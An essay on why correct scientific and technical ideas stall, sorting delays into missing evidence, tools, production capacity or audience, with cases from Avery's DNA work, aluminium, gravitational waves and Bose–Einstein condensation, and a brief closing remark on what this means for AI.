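# Why correct ideas stall: missing evidence, tools, production capacity or audience, and what the difference means for AI

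## Four reasons a correct idea can fail to take effect

A stalled discovery is a correct idea or workable invention that someone has described but that has not yet changed what people believe, make or do. The best-known case is Gregor Mendel's discovery, in 1865, that living things inherit traits through discrete units. According to Zuckerman and Lederberg's *Postmature scientific discovery?* (1986), biologists lost sight of it for thirty-five years. But Eugene Garfield, who owned the first large index of scientific citations, disputed in 1970 that Mendel's work had gone unnoticed, as Mir and Ausloos recount in *Forsaking your own* (2025).

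A correct idea can change nothing for decades for any of four reasons: the evidence for it does not exist yet, nobody has the tools to observe or demonstrate it, nobody can produce the thing it describes reliably and cheaply, or the people whose belief, money or permission it needs turn it down.

The four reasons come from separate literatures, and no single founding text sets them out together. The sociologist Bernard Barber argued in 1961 that scientists resist new ideas, partly because of the prevailing science and partly because of the discoverer's standing. The molecular geneticist Gunther Stent argued in 1972 that some discoveries arrive before anyone can connect them to accepted knowledge. Economists of innovation, following Joseph Schumpeter, wrote more about production and markets. Zuckerman and Lederberg grouped several causes under premature discovery: a poor connection with accepted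 knowledge, an obscure author or place of publication, a clash with religious or political doctrine, and barriers between disciplines. In the four-way division, a poor connection with accepted knowledge is a shortage of evidence, while the other causes mostly concern who read the work and what they were willing to accept.

### Accepted, buildable and used

An idea can succeed in one sense and fail in another. It is accepted when informed people believe it, buildable when somebody can make it work well enough for practical purposes, and used when people outside the workshop or laboratory take it up.

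Aluminium shows how much the length of a delay depends on what counts as its end. The Danish chemist Hans Christian Oersted produced an impure sample in 1825, after which chemists could hardly doubt that the metal existed. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in Ohio and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same economical electrical process for making it. By the late 1930s it had more than 2,000 uses, according to the American Chemical Society's *Production of Aluminum*. The wait was sixty-one years if it ended with the economical process, and about a century if it ended with wide use. People who say that an idea "took" so many years have picked one of these endpoints, usually without saying which.

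Scientists in one field may also accept an idea that those in another doubt or cannot use. In 1944 Oswald Avery and his collaborators reported that DNA could pass a hereditary change from one strain of bacteria to another. Other microbiologists soon repeated the work in more species. Some protein chemists objected that traces of protein might be responsible, although enzymes that destroy protein left the effect intact. Most geneticists worked on higher organisms and could not judge the chemistry. According to Hook (2021), in *Scientific Dissent*, they did not pursue the finding because there was little they could do with it.

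A buildable device has to work well enough to use, not just to demonstrate. Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology at The Roots of Progress, argues in *Epistemic standards for “Why did it take so long to invent X?”* that a device too weak, costly or unreliable for real work might as well not exist. Hero's engine, a small steam turbine known in the first century, did turn, but James Watt's engine produced about a quarter of a million times more torque, by one analysis that Crawford cites. Hero's engine is therefore not evidence that Rome had a practical steam engine and neglected it. Electric lamps also existed before Thomas Edison's, but some needed platinum filaments, which cost too much, and others burned out too quickly.

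This makes buildability a matter of degree, and it is hard to say when an idea became buildable. Stephen Kline and Nathan Rosenberg, quoted in Fagerberg's *Innovation* (2003), warned against treating an innovation as a uniform thing that enters the economy on a precise day. The first versions of nearly all important machines were crude, and later improvements may have mattered more than the original.

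Schumpeter had already divided technological change into invention (creating a technology), innovation (introducing it commercially) and diffusion (its spread), a division W. Brian Arthur restates in *The structure of invention* (2007). These stages resemble "buildable" and "used", with a commercial launch in between. There is no stage for acceptance, and a new product may not need one, since a firm can sell it while experts still argue about why it works. But at first, other scientists can often do nothing with a scientific claim except believe it or not.

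### The four types

Evidence is missing when the observations or connecting knowledge that would give informed people good reason to accept an idea do not yet exist. In 1934 the chemist Ida Noddack suggested that Enrico Fermi's group, which thought it had made elements heavier than uranium, might instead have split the nucleus. She was right, but physicists ignored her suggestion. Hook thinks their scepticism was defensible because the work that supported the idea came later. In *Prematurity and Uniqueness in Scientific Discovery*, Stent calls a discovery "premature" when nobody can yet link its implications to accepted knowledge by simple logical steps.

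A correct idea can stall for lack of tools, when the instruments or methods needed to observe, measure or demonstrate it do not yet exist. Many nineteenth-century biologists believed that bacteria of different shapes were one organism changing with its conditions. Ferdinand Cohn had concluded by 1872 that they were not, but reports of shape-changing continued until 1881, when Robert Koch introduced a simple way of growing pure cultures. Before that, observers could not easily tell whether a bacterium had changed shape or a second kind had contaminated the dish. Cohn was only mostly right, and Zuckerman and Lederberg point out that his followers later dismissed real variation in bacteria as contamination.

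This report treats missing tools and missing evidence separately because they call for different remedies. The two overlap in practice, since a new tool such as Koch's cultures can supply the missing evidence. When the tools exist, somebody has to make more observations or work out how the known facts connect. When they don't, somebody has to invent a method first, because more observations with the old methods may only add to the confusion, as they would have in Koch's case.

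Missing production capacity means someone can show that a thing works, but nobody can make it reliably, cheaply or in useful quantity. Aluminium had this problem from 1825 to 1886. It is the most plentiful metal in the earth's crust, yet it cost about as much as silver, because chemists could free it from its compounds only by a difficult process that used metallic sodium. The United States produced 125 pounds of it in 1884. After Hall's company began production in 1888, the price of an ingot fell from $4.86 a pound that year to 78 cents in 1893, according to the American Chemical Society. Even before Hall's process, people knew that a light metal that does not rust would be worth having. Hall's chemistry teacher was telling students that whoever found a cheap way to make it would earn a fortune.

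An idea has an unreceptive audience when the evidence already supports it but the people whose belief, permission, money or use it needs ignore or refuse it. This happened with aluminium once the company could make it. Manufacturers were reluctant to work with an unfamiliar metal, so the company cast a tea kettle as a sales tool to show them what it could do. A single idea can pass through several of the four types, so each type describes an idea's position at a particular date.

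"Audience" is deliberately broad, covering scientists, buyers, regulators and the users who would have to change how they work. The Department of Energy's *Adoption Readiness Levels*, a scoring scheme that the US government uses for technologies on their way to market, shows the range by grouping 17 risks into four categories. "Market acceptance" covers customers and competitors, among others, while "license to operate" covers the national, state and local objections that can delay a technology even when it makes economic sense. "Value proposition" covers whether the product does what the market requires at a price customers will pay. The inputs needed for production have their own category, "resource maturity". The Department of Energy notes that the US military goes further and uses a separate scale for manufacturability. Both agencies have found it useful to distinguish whether a product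 can be made from whether people will accept it.

Refusal alone does not show that the audience was the problem. Noddack's readers refused her idea too, and in Hook's view they had grounds. An audience can also be unreceptive without being stupid or acting in bad faith. Schumpeter wrote of a "resistance to new ways" at every level of society, which Fagerberg attributes partly to habits that save people effort. But "unreceptive" also covers a buyer who has no use for an invention, not only one who is prejudiced against it.

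All four types concern ideas that somebody has already had. They leave out things that nobody had thought of or thought worth trying, including what Zuckerman and Lederberg call postmature discoveries, which scientists could have made and understood well before they did. The economist Alex Tabarrok, in Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time*, names the stethoscope, general anaesthesia and reinforced concrete as inventions that came very late. Such cases seem to be uncommon. Tabarrok reports that the writer Brian Potter used the AI model Claude to examine whether a wide range of inventions could have come much earlier, and that most could not. Powered flight, for instance, needed an engine with a high power-to-weight ratio. Such engines appeared around 1880, which made flight feasible by the late 1880s at the earliest, not long before the Wright brothers flew in 1903.

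### Crawford's two gates

An earlier scheme, from The Roots of Progress' *When should we be surprised that an invention took “so long”?*, covers some of the same ground. Crawford proposes that two conditions must be met before an invention can happen. The first is technical possibility, which Crawford divides into scientific foundations, components, materials and manufacturing techniques. The second is a market, meaning that somebody can supply the invention commercially at a price someone will pay. Crawford counts how long people "waited" only from the point when both conditions are met.

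After that, four factors affect how long the wait lasts: the amount of research effort, the speed of communication among researchers, the size of the opportunity, and social or moral restrictions. Given these factors, Crawford is not surprised if a recent invention took many years, one from the eighteenth or nineteenth century took several decades, and an earlier one took centuries. The gap of more than fifty years between Thomas Newcomen's steam engine and Watt's is normal by this standard.

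| Crawford's category, with an example | Nearest of the four types | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific foundations: no antibiotics before the germ theory | Missing evidence | Partial. Without the foundations, often nobody has stated the idea, so nothing has stalled |
| Components: no aeroplane before the internal combustion engine | Missing tools until one specimen works, missing production capacity afterwards | Partial |
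| Materials: no skyscrapers before cheap steel girders | Missing production capacity | Close |
| Manufacturing techniques: precision machining for gears, chains and bearings | Missing production capacity | Close |
| Market: a Korean movable-type press before Gutenberg's, which found none | Unreceptive audience | Partial. It covers buyers only, and a price that is too high may be a fault of production |
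| Social and moral strictures: controversy over birth control in the 1900s | Unreceptive audience | Close in content, but Crawford treats strictures as a cause of delay and not as a gate |
| No category | Missing tools for observing or measuring, as with Koch's cultures | None |

Most of the mismatches arise because Crawford asks when an invention could first have appeared, while the four types describe what held back an idea that somebody had already stated. An inventor whose machine works and sells doesn't also have to convince other scientists. Mendel and Noddack had no product to sell, so they needed other scientists to accept their ideas.

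Missing components do not fit neatly into the four types. Leonardo da Vinci had some quite advanced ideas for an aeroplane, and Fagerberg attributes their failure to a lack of materials, production skills and, above all, a power source. This case fits better under missing tools than missing production capacity, although calling an engine a tool stretches the word. The two types differ in whether a working example exists, and nobody could build even one machine that flew, so there was no means of demonstrating the idea.

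The market gate has a similar difficulty, because it combines two things that the four types separate. Before 1886 aluminium had almost no market at the price of silver, so one could say that it failed at Crawford's second gate. But salesmanship would not have helped until somebody found a cheaper way to make it. Crawford blames the Korean press's failure on the lack of a market, but does not discuss whether a cheaper press would have found one. A historian would need to know that before attributing the failure to a missing audience.

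Crawford could not think of a gap in the history of invention that this model fails to explain. A commenter on the essay called this a weakness, because if social context can explain any leftover delay, no delay could count against the model. The same objection applies to the four types if "the audience was unreceptive" is used for whatever the other three do not explain. That explanation needs its own evidence, such as a record of people who understood the case for an idea, could have acted on it and declined.

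The type of obstacle could matter for an AI that can carry out its own plans through software, money, machines or hired people, as well as give advice. Such a system might need to persuade fewer people than a human inventor would, but it could not use a factory or a material that did not exist. Dario Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* describes a "powerful AI" that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. How much such a system could change, and how soon, may depend on which of the four obstacles usually holds good ideas back.

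## The case that the evidence was missing

Saying that a discovery stalled for lack of evidence also defends the people who ignored the discovery. Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy, made this defence in general terms, as did Gunther Stent and Ernest Hook. All three thought that false leads would overwhelm scientists who pursued every claim unconnected with accepted knowledge, and that avoiding this meant occasionally ignoring a correct claim.

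*The Republic of Science* (Polanyi, 1962) argues that journal editors have to keep out "cranks, frauds and bunglers", and that in doing so they often reject papers merely because the conclusions look unsound in the light of current knowledge. Even a distinguished scientist's published work may be ignored. In 1947 Lord Rayleigh published some simple experiments that seemed to show hydrogen atoms giving a metal wire energies of up to a hundred electron volts. Polanyi thought that this, if true, would have been far more revolutionary than nuclear fission. The physicists he asked could find no fault with the experiments, but they didn't believe the result or think the experiments worth repeating, and Polanyi thought they missed nothing by ignoring them.

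Polanyi wanted scientists to do more than agree with one another. They also value originality, and he thought a profession should teach its orthodoxy partly so that newcomers can find where it is wrong. He granted that scientific opinion would sometimes suppress good work for a time, but wrote that "these risks have to be taken".

Stent wanted a test for prematurity that didn't depend on whether anyone had built on the discovery, because otherwise "premature" would only mean "unappreciated". In Scientific American in 1972, he called a discovery premature if its implications "cannot be connected by a series of simple logical steps" to generally accepted knowledge. What scientists accept may be false, so a mistaken belief can make a correct discovery premature. Scientists may also know all about a premature discovery, and even think it important, without being able to do much with it.

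Hook applies Stent's test to hypotheses as well as discoveries, and describes what happened when scientists investigated some unlikely claims. Many laboratories tried to repeat Martin Fleischmann's 1989 report of nuclear fusion at ordinary temperatures, and nearly all failed. Researchers at the Mayo Clinic tested Linus Pauling's claim that large doses of vitamin C could cure cancer, and got negative results. These cases show that checking takes effort, but not how often an unconnected claim turns out to be right, and the case for neglecting such claims depends heavily on that rate.

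Hook gathered responses to Stent from scientists, historians and philosophers in *Prematurity in Scientific Discovery*. According to the historian Stephen Brush, they did not come to agree about prematurity.

### Avery's transforming substance

Stent's main example is Oswald Avery's work on the pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia. Virulent strains have a sugar capsule that harmless strains have lost. In 1928 the English pathologist Fred Griffith injected mice with live harmless bacteria of one type and dead virulent bacteria of another. The mice died, and their blood contained live bacteria of the second type. Something had passed from the dead cells to the living ones and given them a capsule that their descendants inherited.

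Avery's laboratory at the Rockefeller Institute in New York studied this phenomenon for most of the next 15 years. In 1944, Avery, MacLeod and McCarty reported in *Studies on the Chemical Nature of the Substance Inducing Transformation* that 75 litres of culture yielded only 10 to 25 milligrams of the purified substance. Its ratio of nitrogen to phosphorus averaged 1.67, compared with a theoretical 1.69 for DNA. Enzymes that digest protein or RNA left its activity intact. The only enzyme preparations that destroyed the activity also broke down known samples of DNA.

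A further test used blood serum, which contains an enzyme that breaks down DNA. Heating dog serum to 60°C stopped it from breaking down DNA and from destroying the transforming substance. Rabbit serum did not completely lose either ability until it reached 65°C. This suggested that the same enzyme had both effects, and therefore that the transforming substance was DNA. The substance was still active at one part in 600 million. But Avery and colleagues took no position on whether they had isolated a gene, and they allowed that minute traces of something else might be responsible.

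The result was hard to accept because most chemists thought DNA had a simple structure. Phoebus Levene, also at the Rockefeller Institute, had proposed the tetranucleotide hypothesis, on which DNA contained equal amounts of four chemical units. Until well into the 1930s, chemists generally thought the molecule consisted of just one of each. When they learned that it was far larger, many assumed the same four units repeated in a fixed order. Such a molecule would be the same in every organism, as starch is, and could not hold the information that distinguishes one gene from another. Proteins vary enormously, so biologists assumed that genes were made of protein. The physicist turned geneticist Max Delbrück later recalled that people had thought DNA "a stupid substance". Avery's team had itself used the tetranucleotide structure to calculate the theoretical ratio of nitrogen to phosphorus.

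Stent's evidence of neglect comes from a 1950 symposium marking fifty years of genetics. Only one of the twenty essayists gave Avery's discovery more than a passing mention, and he doubted that the substance was pure DNA. He was evidently Alfred Mirsky, a biochemist at the Rockefeller Institute. Wyatt (1972), in *When does Information become Knowledge*, describes a page that Mirsky wrote for a 1950 meeting and devoted almost entirely to arguing that a protein impurity or a virus had caused the transformation. Hermann Muller, then the leading theorist of the gene, did not mention Avery or DNA in his essay on the nature of the gene.

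Muller knew of the work and had summarised it in a lecture to the Royal Society in 1945. Wyatt suspected that many others had overlooked it. The paper's title and summary contained no genetic terms, and British libraries held only thirty-six copies of the journal, most of them in medical or veterinary libraries. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg disagreed. In *Reply to H. V. Wyatt* (1972), he recalled that Avery's name was so familiar to geneticists that they often left out the citation.

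The citation count supports Lederberg. Stegenga (2011), in *The Chemical Characterization of the Gene*, reports more than 300 citations between 1945 and 1954, although many of the early ones came from people who had worked on transformation. Stent also rejected the idea that Avery was too modest to publicise his discovery effectively. Many people knew about the discovery, but few treated it as proof that genes are made of DNA.

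### What had changed by 1952

Stegenga thinks the doubters had good grounds in 1944, and that later work removed those grounds one at a time. Many geneticists were not sure that bacteria had genes at all. Lederberg and Edward Tatum settled that in 1946 by showing that bacteria exchange and recombine hereditary traits. Avery had also shown the transfer of only one trait in one species. According to Cobb's *A Speculative History of DNA* (2016), André Boivin in France quickly supplied supporting evidence from another bacterium, *E. coli*, and by 1951 Rollin Hotchkiss had transferred further traits in the pneumococcus.

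The biochemist Erwin Chargaff refuted the tetranucleotide hypothesis, which held that every DNA molecule repeated the same set of four units. After reading the 1944 paper, he switched his laboratory from lipoproteins to nucleic acids, according to the National Library of Medicine's *After the Discovery*. By 1950 he had found that the proportions of the four bases, the parts that distinguish DNA's units, differ widely between species. This ruled out a fixed repeating set and meant that DNA could, at least in principle, vary enough to carry heredity.

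In 1952 Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase approached the question with phages, viruses that infect bacteria and consist of little more than DNA and protein. They labelled the protein with radioactive sulphur and the DNA with radioactive phosphorus, let the phages infect bacteria, and then used a blender to tear off whatever remained on the surface of the cells. Their paper, *Independent Functions of Viral Protein and Nucleic Acid in Growth of Bacteriophage*, reports that blending removed 75 per cent of the sulphur but only 15 per cent of the phosphorus. The infected cells could still produce new phages, which contained less than 1 per cent of the parents' radioactive sulphur but 30 per cent or more of their radioactive phosphorus.

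Hershey and Chase inferred that the phage's protein was a coat that helped inject the DNA, and that this protein probably had no role in the phage's growth inside the cell. They had not determined whether any sulphur-free material other than DNA also entered the cell, and they warned against drawing further chemical conclusions.

Stent called the impact of this experiment "immediate and dramatic", yet its chemical evidence was no stronger than Avery's. Stegenga and Wyatt both point out that protein could have contaminated the material that entered the cells, as it could have contaminated Avery's extract, but that critics did not press the objection this time. Stegenga's explanation is that two unrelated methods now agreed, and each made the other more credible.

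Loyalty may have played a part too. Hershey was a leading member of the phage group, the circle of biologists around Delbrück and Salvador Luria that Stent joined in 1948. René Dubos, who had worked with Avery, recalled that some of its members found the orthodox chemical approach pedestrian. Hershey's experiment may have persuaded them partly because it used phages and came from one of their own. It took longer to persuade biologists outside the group. When James Watson read Hershey's account of the experiment to more than 400 microbiologists at Oxford in 1952, he found almost nobody interested. Around 1960, some leading textbooks still described genes as proteins or as compounds of protein and nucleic acid.

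### Polanyi's own rejected theory

Polanyi had a correct theory of his own rejected. Between 1914 and 1916 he published an account of adsorption, the process by which gas molecules stick to a solid surface. He assumed that the force on a molecule depends only on its position, not on whether other molecules are nearby. According to Stent, he had strong experimental evidence. But physicists had just discovered how much electrical forces contribute to holding matter together, and the leading authorities concluded that adsorption must be electrical too. If it were, the gas molecules would affect one another, contrary to Polanyi's assumption.

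The authorities thought the theory ridiculous. Polanyi believed that defending it would have ruined his career if he had not also published on more acceptable subjects. In the 1930s, a new quantum-mechanical theory of the forces between molecules made it conceivable that gases behave as his experiments indicated, but chemists did not rediscover his work until the 1950s.

Half a century after first publishing the theory, Polanyi wrote that this "miscarriage of the scientific method" was unavoidable. He argued that scientists need a shared view of the nature of things to work together, so they must presume that evidence against that view is invalid. In his view, they should disregard such evidence even when they cannot explain it, in the hope that it will prove false or irrelevant.

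Polanyi's defence of the rule deserves a hearing because he had suffered greatly under it. But his defence applies better to the early years of the delay than to the later ones. From the 1930s, his theory could be reached by logical steps from accepted physics, so by Stent's criterion it was no longer premature. Stent attributes the further delay to how authoritatively experts had dismissed the theory as a crackpot idea. The later delay is therefore a case of an unreceptive audience, since the dismissal persisted after the reasons for it had gone.

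### Judging prematurity in the present

Mendel's work is another of Stent's examples. Like Avery's, it is easy to classify now that everyone knows Mendel was right. Stent said his criterion also works without hindsight, and named two claims he considered premature in 1972.

One was memory transfer. About ten years earlier, some psychologists had begun to report that untrained animals could acquire a learned task after being injected with or fed tissue extract from trained animals. They proposed that molecules such as RNA stored the memory. Other researchers had trouble repeating the experiments, and Stent allowed that the results might be false. But few neurophysiologists had tried to check them, although a positive result would have been extremely important. Stent thought it made sense that they hadn't, because nobody could see how a brain that worked as neurophysiologists believed could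 write its experiences into such molecules or read them back.

Stent's other example was extrasensory perception. In 1948 he heard Luria argue about it with R. E. Roberts, a colleague who thought experiments with molecular beams might show whether minds can influence matter. Luria told Roberts that nobody who discussed such rubbish could claim to be a scientist. Roberts thought refusing to look was unscientific. Stent could not decide between them until he read C. West Churchman, a colleague at Berkeley, who argued that without a hypothesis about how extrasensory perception works, nobody can tell whether it is the only possible explanation of a set of observations. Stent concluded that Roberts would have been wasting his time, because even a positive result would have been premature.

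Research on memory transfer faded during the 1970s, as laboratories still had trouble repeating the results. In 2018, however, David Glanzman's group at the University of California, Los Angeles, reported that RNA from sea slugs sensitised by electric shocks made untrained slugs respond more strongly to touch. Sensitisation is a much simpler form of learning than the early experimenters claimed to have transferred, and most neuroscientists still think that the connections between nerve cells store memories.

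Stent was right that we can judge at the time whether a claim connects with accepted knowledge. But calling an unconnected claim "premature" suggests that it will eventually be accepted, and his criterion gives no reason to expect that. In 1944, it would have grouped the claim that genes are made of DNA with claims of extrasensory perception. We can use it to predict which claims scientists will leave alone, but not to identify the few among them that scientists ought to pursue.

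### Missing evidence, or readers who could not judge it?

The reactions to Avery that Hook describes among microbiologists, protein chemists and geneticists do not all point to missing evidence.

The chemists' suspicion of protein contamination was reasonable at first. According to Stegenga, Avery's chemical tests could have missed protein that made up as much as 5 per cent of the sample. In 1946 Maclyn McCarty and Avery responded by destroying the transforming substance with a purified enzyme that breaks down DNA. The enzyme could also digest a little protein, but Bearn (1985) reports in *Avery, MacLeod, and McCarty* that detecting this took 100,000 times as much enzyme as destroying the transforming substance did.

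In 1950 Mirsky was still arguing that the substance might need traces of protein too small for the tests to detect, an objection that hardly any purification could have met. Wyatt adds that Mirsky seems not to have known about Hotchkiss's experiments in the same institute, which appeared to rule out contamination. The chemists had lacked evidence in 1944, but by 1950 their best-known sceptic was rejecting or overlooking it.

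The dispute about protein does not explain why so few geneticists took up the work. Muller thought the substance was probably a gene, partly because he accepted Mirsky's argument that it still had protein attached. As Bearn points out, doubts about its chemistry could therefore make it look more like a gene, and geneticists had a reason to pursue it whichever side was right.

The geneticists knew little biochemistry, but learning it would not have helped them much. Wyatt observes that classical geneticists could not use transformation in their own experiments, and knowing more chemistry would not have given them a way to transform a fruit fly. Lederberg and Francis Ryan tried to transform mutants of the mould *Neurospora* using DNA extract, but they failed and thought the result not worth reporting. These geneticists needed a method that worked on their organisms, so their difficulty was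 closer to missing tools than to a fault in the audience.

Expertise did matter in Chargaff's case. Most readers doubted Avery's result because it contradicted the tetranucleotide hypothesis, but the contradiction led Chargaff to examine DNA more closely. Others also saw the implication. The virologist Macfarlane Burnet, who visited Avery before the paper appeared, wrote home that Avery had isolated a pure gene in the form of DNA. In 1945 the geneticist Sewall Wright wrote that the results suggested the "chemical isolation and transfer of a gene".

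Stent often wondered how his career would have gone if he had been astute enough to draw the same conclusion in 1948, four years before Hershey and Chase. If he lacked only astuteness, the logical steps were already available by then, so the discovery was no longer premature by his own criterion.

The 1944 paper gave informed readers good reason to investigate DNA, but not yet enough reason to believe that genes are made of it. Polanyi, Stent and Hook have a strong case that scientists may disbelieve a claim unconnected to accepted knowledge, but a weaker case for leaving it untested, because evidence can stay missing until someone looks for it. Lederberg thought the neglect of Griffith's discovery between 1928 and the Second World War was stranger than the neglect of the 1944 paper. He wrote that experiments on a wider range of inherited traits were technically possible at least twenty years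 before anyone tried them.

The same distinction applies to Ida Noddack's suggestion of nuclear fission. Hook defends its early doubters, along with those who doubted that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers. Noddack had done no experiment to support her suggestion, so physicists had little reason to believe it. But chemists already had methods for identifying the lighter elements that a split nucleus would leave behind. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found one of them, barium, at the end of 1938 while looking for something else.

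## The case that the tools were missing

Unlike the chemists who could have tested Noddack's suggestion, physicists in 1916 had no way to test Albert Einstein's prediction of gravitational waves, the ripples in space that accelerating masses give off. The effect is so small that nobody detected it directly until 2015. On one view of the history of science, the pace of discovery usually depends on when the necessary instruments become available.

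The physicist Freeman Dyson defended this view in a talk that Rickard (2022) excerpts in *Tool-driven Scientific Revolutions*. Dyson thought that Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* had misled a generation of readers by discussing concepts and hardly ever mentioning tools. Besides quantum mechanics, which was Kuhn's model, Dyson counted six major revolutions driven by new concepts in the past five hundred years (those of Copernicus, Newton, Darwin, Maxwell, Einstein and Freud) and about twenty driven by new tools. Scientists use new concepts to explain old things in new ways, while new tools let them discover new things that then need explaining. Dyson's main examples were the telescope and X-ray diffraction, which reveals the structure of large molecules.

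Dyson did not list the twenty or give a rule for counting them, so the ratio is only an informed impression. The two kinds of revolution also overlap. The Copernican revolution, which Dyson classed as concept-driven, got some of its best evidence from a tool-driven one. Copernicus published his sun-centred astronomy in 1543, but Galileo needed a telescope to see, in 1610, that Venus goes through a full set of phases, which Ptolemy's earth-centred system could not explain.

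### Krauss's count of major discoveries

*Redefining the scientific method* (Krauss, 2024) gives a more systematic count, covering 761 discoveries. Of these, 533 won a Nobel Prize between 1901 and 2022, and the other 228 come from seven books that list the hundred greatest scientists and their discoveries. Krauss checked the main publication on each discovery for observation, experiments, hypothesis tests, and "sophisticated" methods or instruments, meaning ones that extend people's senses or reasoning.

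Observation played a part in 94 per cent of the discoveries, hypothesis testing in 81 per cent and experiments in 75 per cent. Every discovery required a sophisticated method or instrument, and Krauss concludes that discovery is impossible without such tools.

This conclusion depends largely on Krauss's definition, which counts mathematics and statistics as sophisticated methods. Roger Penrose's 1965 proof about black holes involved no observation or experiment, but it qualifies because it used mathematics. Einstein's prediction of gravitational waves would also count as tool-based, although he needed no apparatus to make it. It is hard to think of a modern discovery that wouldn't qualify.

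The timing of discoveries is better evidence. In *Predictable serendipity* (2026), Krauss studied more than 750 major discoveries, about one in six of which involved a reported stroke of luck. Krauss found that these lucky discoveries tended to come soon after a powerful new tool, and that other researchers could have made them with the same tool. For instance, an improved microscope revealed cells, and a new spectrograph revealed the first planet outside the solar system. If discoveries cluster just after a tool appears, the lack of that tool was probably holding them back. Krauss also cites the discharge tube that revealed X-rays, but this example fits the pattern less well, because physicists had been using similar tubes for about twenty years when Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in 1895.

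In *Discovery tools*, Krauss (2026) adds that 149 of the 533 Nobel-winning discoveries were themselves methods or tools. The inventors of the ten most widely used of these were generally trying to overcome a defect in an existing tool, which fits Dyson's view that tools have their own history and do not simply follow from theories.

### Predicted first or observed first

In *Two Types of Natural Kind Discovery*, the philosopher Samuel Schindler (2025) measures how long it took to observe things that had been predicted. He starts from Kuhn's idea that discovering a new kind of thing requires both observing that it exists and correctly explaining what it is, in either order. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson almost fifty years before anyone observed it. They observed superconductivity, the disappearance of electrical resistance in some very cold materials, 46 years before anyone explained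 it correctly.

Schindler counted 71 separate achievements honoured by the physics Nobel Prizes from 1972 to 2024. Of these, 27 were instruments or techniques and 33 were discoveries of new kinds of things or new properties of known ones.

| Order | Discoveries | Median delay between the two steps | Mean delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed first, explained afterwards | 19 | 1 year | 13.1 years |
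| Predicted first, observed afterwards | 14 | 38 years | 26.9 years |

Physicists usually explained a surprising observation quickly, in six cases within the same year. A few long waits, such as the one for an explanation of superconductivity, raise the mean. Predictions typically took decades to confirm. Schindler attributes this delay to how hard the necessary experiments can be to build, as with the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator that produced the Higgs boson.

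The delays come from a small and unusual sample. Schindler notes that the Nobel committee may favour predictions that were especially hard to confirm, which would make the typical delay look too long. But the sample excludes predictions that still cannot be tested for lack of apparatus, so the longest delays are missing. Gravitational waves also seem to account for two of the fourteen predicted discoveries (the 1993 and 2017 prizes).

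A long delay also doesn't always mean that the tools were missing. Theorists developed the big bang theory in the 1940s, but few physicists took it very seriously until 1965, when Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson came across the faint radiation left over from the early universe. Schindler classes this discovery as observed first because the theory had not guided the two astronomers. That is reasonable, but it leaves out the wait of nearly twenty years, which may have been due as much to the lack of a receptive audience as to the limits of radio receivers.

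### Gravitational waves

A passing gravitational wave stretches space in one direction and squeezes it in another. Physicists express its strength as strain, the change in a length divided by that length. The first wave detected had a peak strain of about 10⁻²¹, a change of one part in a thousand billion billion.

The detector, LIGO, has two sites in the United States, about 3,000 kilometres apart. At each site, a laser beam splits and travels down two perpendicular arms, each four kilometres long, to mirrors that reflect it back. Recombining the two halves of the beam reveals any difference between the arms' lengths. A strain of 10⁻²¹ changes a four-kilometre arm by 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ metres, roughly a four-hundredth of the width of a proton. Detecting a change that small requires the instrument's own noise to be much smaller, and Krauss reports that LIGO can measure a change of a ten-thousandth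 of a proton's width.

LIGO's history is good evidence that the search lacked sensitivity. The first version ran on and off from 2002 to 2010 and detected nothing. Physicists did not change their minds about the theory over the next five years, but engineers rebuilt the detectors with better lasers, mirrors and protection from vibration, making them three to five times as sensitive at the most important frequencies. A detector three times as sensitive can pick up the same event from three times as far away, so it covers about 27 times the volume of space. The rebuilt detectors recorded their first wave on 14 September 2015, days before their first official observing run was due to start.

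But missing apparatus accounts for only part of the 99 years. In 1936 Einstein briefly concluded that gravitational waves did not exist, and until the late 1950s theorists disagreed about whether the waves could carry energy. So the connecting theory was also incomplete for the first forty years. In 1969 Joseph Weber announced that large aluminium cylinders in his laboratory had registered gravitational waves, but other groups built similar detectors and could not confirm his result. An inadequate method had produced confusion, as it had in the study of bacteria before Koch's pure cultures.

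Physicists also had strong evidence for the waves long before LIGO. In 1974 Russell Hulse and Joseph Taylor used a radio telescope to discover a pulsar, a dead star that emits regular radio pulses, in orbit around another dead star. Timing the pulses showed that the orbit was shrinking at about the rate expected if gravitational waves were carrying its energy away. *Big and Small* (2010) dates this work to between 1974 and 1978 in its list of astronomical discoveries that won Nobel Prizes. Physicists therefore waited about sixty years for good evidence, and by 2015 few of them doubted that the waves existed. LIGO added direct detection, which gave them a way to study collisions between black holes.

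### Bose–Einstein condensation

In 1924 the Indian physicist Satyendra Nath Bose sent Einstein a new way of counting particles of light. Einstein applied it to atoms, and by 1925 had concluded that in a cold and dense enough gas, a large share of the atoms would fall into the same lowest-energy state. Physicists now call this a Bose–Einstein condensate. Only certain kinds of atom can form one, including some forms of rubidium and sodium.

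In quantum mechanics every atom has a wavelength, which grows as the atom slows down. Condensation begins when the wavelengths are about as long as the gaps between atoms. More exactly, *nλ³* has to reach about 2.6, where *n* is the number of atoms per unit of volume and *λ* is their typical wavelength at a given temperature. Compressing or cooling the gas raises this number, but compression is of little use because almost every substance turns liquid or solid when it is both dense and very cold. The gas therefore has to stay far thinner than air, and the thinner it is, the colder it has to be.

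Not all physicists accepted the prediction at first. In 1927 George Uhlenbeck argued that the sudden change was a mathematical error, but he withdrew the objection about ten years later. In 1938 Fritz London proposed that condensation explained why liquid helium flows without friction at very low temperatures. London was largely right, but the atoms in liquid helium affect one another so strongly that only about a tenth of them condense. Helium was therefore a poor test of Einstein's prediction for a gas.

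Nobody had a way to make a thin gas cold enough. The eventual method used lasers, whose forerunner, the maser, dates from 1954. Laser light from opposing directions can slow atoms down, a technique called Doppler cooling, which Krauss dates to Steven Chu's work in 1985. Refined versions cooled atoms to within millionths of a degree of absolute zero, but typically left *nλ³* about a million times too small.

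Eric Cornell and Carl Wieman's group in Colorado cooled rubidium atoms further by holding them in a magnetic trap and letting the fastest ones escape, much as a cup of coffee cools by losing steam. In June 1995 they produced a condensate at about 170 billionths of a degree above absolute zero. Wolfgang Ketterle's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made one from sodium later that year. The two groups succeeded within months of each other after a wait of seventy years, so they had probably been waiting for the same techniques.

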